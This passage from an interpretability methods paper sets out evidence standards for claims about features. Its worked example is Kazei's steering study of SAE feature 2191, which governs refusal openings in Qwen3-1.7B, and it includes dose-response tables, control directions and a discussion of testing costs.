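The rows marked "published" follow existing proposals, with wording from Joshi and colleagues and controls from Eftekharizadeh and from Lamsiyah and colleagues. The comparison with a text-only classifier applies a definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), under which a state encodes a feature only if using the state improves on a specified predictor that doesn't use it. The rows marked "synthesis" combine tests from several sources in a form that the proposals discussed here don't set out. The 50% threshold follows from the word "most". Barez and colleagues describe a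 suitable test for the restored share, in which the part is copied from a run with the relevant information into a run whose input lacks that information.

None of the rows permits "the refusal feature" or "the mechanism", because "the" implies that nothing else has the same function. Each permitted sentence also needs to state the model, layer, tokens, kind of prompts and range of doses it applies to. The checklist by Joshi and colleagues has a line for this scope, including where the claim stops applying.

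The choice of prompts matters even for a component that has passed several tests. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) distinguishes restoring a component's state in the same prompt from moving it to a prompt that calls for a different computation. Restoring the state may repair the damage from removing it, but only moving it to a new prompt tests whether it keeps its supposed effect in another context.

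A smooth dose-response curve plays a smaller part in the table than its use in papers might suggest:

- It is irrelevant to whether a feature is readable, because reading involves no intervention.
- For showing that a change in the feature changes the behaviour, a curve is helpful, but one dose with good controls can be enough. A curve becomes necessary when the claim is about amounts, such as "more of the feature produces more refusals" or an EC50, and the rule on the number of doses then applies. Only a claim of gradual control needs it to be smooth, since a feature that works like a switch produces a step.
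- For normal use, a curve helps only where the doses stay within the feature's natural range.
- For the claim about most of the effect, its shape is irrelevant, because the shares compare the behaviour with and without the feature.

### Feature 2191: refusing or starting to refuse

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied how small models respond to questions they can't answer. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, refused 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. Kazei checked whether the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, differed between the refusals and the wrong answers.

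A probe distinguished the model's refusals from its wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the best classifier that used only the question. SAE feature 2191 was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. It makes the model likely to begin with "As", and nearly all of this model's refusals start with phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The feature's direction alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.944 for the probe. The feature can therefore help distinguish refusals from wrong answers, but only the probe was compared with the question-only classifier.

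Kazei then pushed the last layer's output at that one token and checked whether the answer opened like a refusal. The table shows the share of answers that did, for 201 questions the model had answered wrongly. Doses are fractions of the state's average length. The last column is for a direction that Kazei trained to produce such openings.

| Dose | Probe's direction | Feature 2191 | Direction trained for openings |
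|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| 0.06 | 17% | 27% | 34% |
| 0.12 | 22% | 40% | 54% |
| 0.21 | 29% | 64% | 97% |
| 0.30 | 35% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.46 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.91 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The probe is the better classifier, but its direction again has a weaker effect on the behaviour. It reaches 50% at a dose of about 0.51, compared with about 0.16 for feature 2191. The two directions have a cosine of only 0.25.

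The effect of a given dose depends heavily on the questions or on how the effect was measured. In a separate test on 30 wrong answers, feature 2191 produced no refusal openings at a dose of 0.12, 11 at 0.24 and 30 at 0.46. If the true rate at 0.12 were 40%, as in the table, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be less than one in a million.

The choice of which response to measure matters even more. Even when nearly all the answers to 30 such questions opened like refusals, a judge counted only about 30% of them as refusals. The others went on to give an answer, for example "As of 2024" followed by the name of the wrong film director. Kazei also forced the model to begin with "As" without changing the hidden state, and 37% of the answers became refusals. The feature seems to select the first word, and the model then continues as it would after any such opening. However, 30 questions per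 condition are too few to show that the two methods are equivalent.

For controls, Kazei used three random directions of equal length and one probe direction trained on shuffled labels. At doses from 0.3 to 0.9, the controls produced full refusals in at most 13% of wrong answers, compared with 27–30% for feature 2191, and refusal openings in at most 40%. In the opposite direction at a dose of 0.3, the controls left at least 29 of 30 refusals intact, while feature 2191 turned 70% into wrong answers.

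These are large differences, but ranking the feature against four controls can't give a p-value below 0.20. The shuffled control also tests how Kazei trained the probe, but not how Kazei picked one feature out of 32,768. A closer control would repeat the selection with shuffled labels and steer with the top-ranked feature. The closest comparison in the study is a feature for apologetic language, which was active on 97% of refusals. Steering with it at doses where feature 2191 had its full effect produced no apologies and eight refusals in 60 answers.

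Very large doses give a different picture:

| Outcome of pushing feature 2191 towards refusal | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that become refusals | 0% | 30% | 27% | 23% |
| Refusals that become wrong answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Correct answers that stay correct | 100% | 60% | 50% | 77% |

A push towards refusal at 1.8 times the state's length turned almost a quarter of the refusals into wrong answers. The probability that a response would open with a refusal stayed at 100%, so a tester who measured only the first word would have seen a plateau. One random direction also eliminated 16 of 30 refusals at a dose of −1.2. Kazei therefore relies on doses no longer than the state, though even within that range a dose of 0.3 eliminated 40% of the correct answers.

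The evidence supports the claim that changing the feature changes the behaviour, as long as the behaviour is defined narrowly and the small number of controls is mentioned. A claim that states its scope might read: "In Qwen3-1.7B, on questions it would otherwise answer wrongly, adding feature 2191's direction after the last layer at the question's final token, at 0.3 to 0.9 of the state's length, makes over 90% of answers open like refusals and turns about 30% into refusals."

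It is still unclear whether the model normally uses the feature, because Kazei only added and subtracted the direction and never removed, scaled or patched the feature's own value. The feature's activation averages 268 on refusals and 93 on wrong answers. If the SAE's directions have length 1, the difference of 175 corresponds to a dose of about 0.11. Adding roughly that dose produced refusal openings on 40% of the questions in the larger set and none in the smaller set. Subtracting a dose of 0.3 doesn't show whether the model normally uses the feature, because it removes about 500 from an activation that averages 268 on refusals, and an SAE feature never falls below zero. A direct test would set the feature to zero on refusals, and copy its value from a refused question into a similar one that the model gets wrong.

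Kazei goes further and concludes that the probe direction works through feature 2191 specifically. One could test this by removing the feature's component from the probe direction and steering along the remainder. Kazei's analysis suggests the remainder would still have some effect, because it promotes other refusal openings such as "There".

The claim that the feature accounts for most of the effect also lacks direct support. It looks doubtful for complete refusals, because forcing the opening word produced a refusal only about a third of the time.

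### Too strict, too lax or too costly

Under the table's requirements, a developer who only wants to control a model doesn't need to find out how it normally works. They need to run the tests for changing the behaviour, with the prompts and doses that the product will use. Lamsiyah and colleagues also accept that a feature can stay useful for control after its mechanistic interpretation has failed.

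Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard. They point out that steering vectors become miscalibrated on unfamiliar text and that edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone rephrases the question. In their view, success on a test task carries over to other situations only if the test has ruled out other internal explanations that would fail there. This is a good reason to require evidence of more than control when a failure would be dangerous and the developer can't test every situation in advance. For a low-stakes product, testing on realistic prompts is probably a better use of time. Even control alone needs a careful definition. With feature 2191, a developer who judged responses by their opening words would ship a model that sounds cautious and then usually answers anyway.

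The opposite complaint is that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that trained feed-forward networks contained many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and that each circuit had several valid interpretations, even under strict causal criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this partly to overdetermination, where each of several mechanisms is enough to produce the same behaviour. Feature 2191 is a mild example, because Kazei found three quite different directions that all produce refusal openings.

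The objection is correct about uniqueness, which is why the table permits only "this feature" and never "the feature". It weakens the narrower claims less, because two directions can both change a behaviour. A wrong explanation is also less likely to pass if testers use it to predict the results of interventions that played no part in finding it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats this as the highest of its six levels of evidence. Testers can also repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices and found that evidence about circuits did not hold across them. Testers should therefore report the range of results across these choices, not only the result from the preferred one.

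Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of work is a constraint, because interventions take many runs and people may have to label the outputs. Most of this work is avoidable. With 200 prompts, a nine-dose sweep of the feature requires 1,800 answers. Running 99 control directions at every dose would add 178,200, but running them at one dose chosen in advance adds only 19,800. Testers can also start with the tests that take the least computing and stop when a claim fails.

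Kazei ran all the experiments on one laptop with 16 GB of memory. For pushes after the last layer, the first word can be recomputed from saved states without rerunning the rest of the model, so hundreds of controls would have taken very little computing. Larger models and earlier layers need far more, and some teams won't have enough to run the tests for normal use. They can still publish their findings, worded as the strongest claim whose tests they ran.
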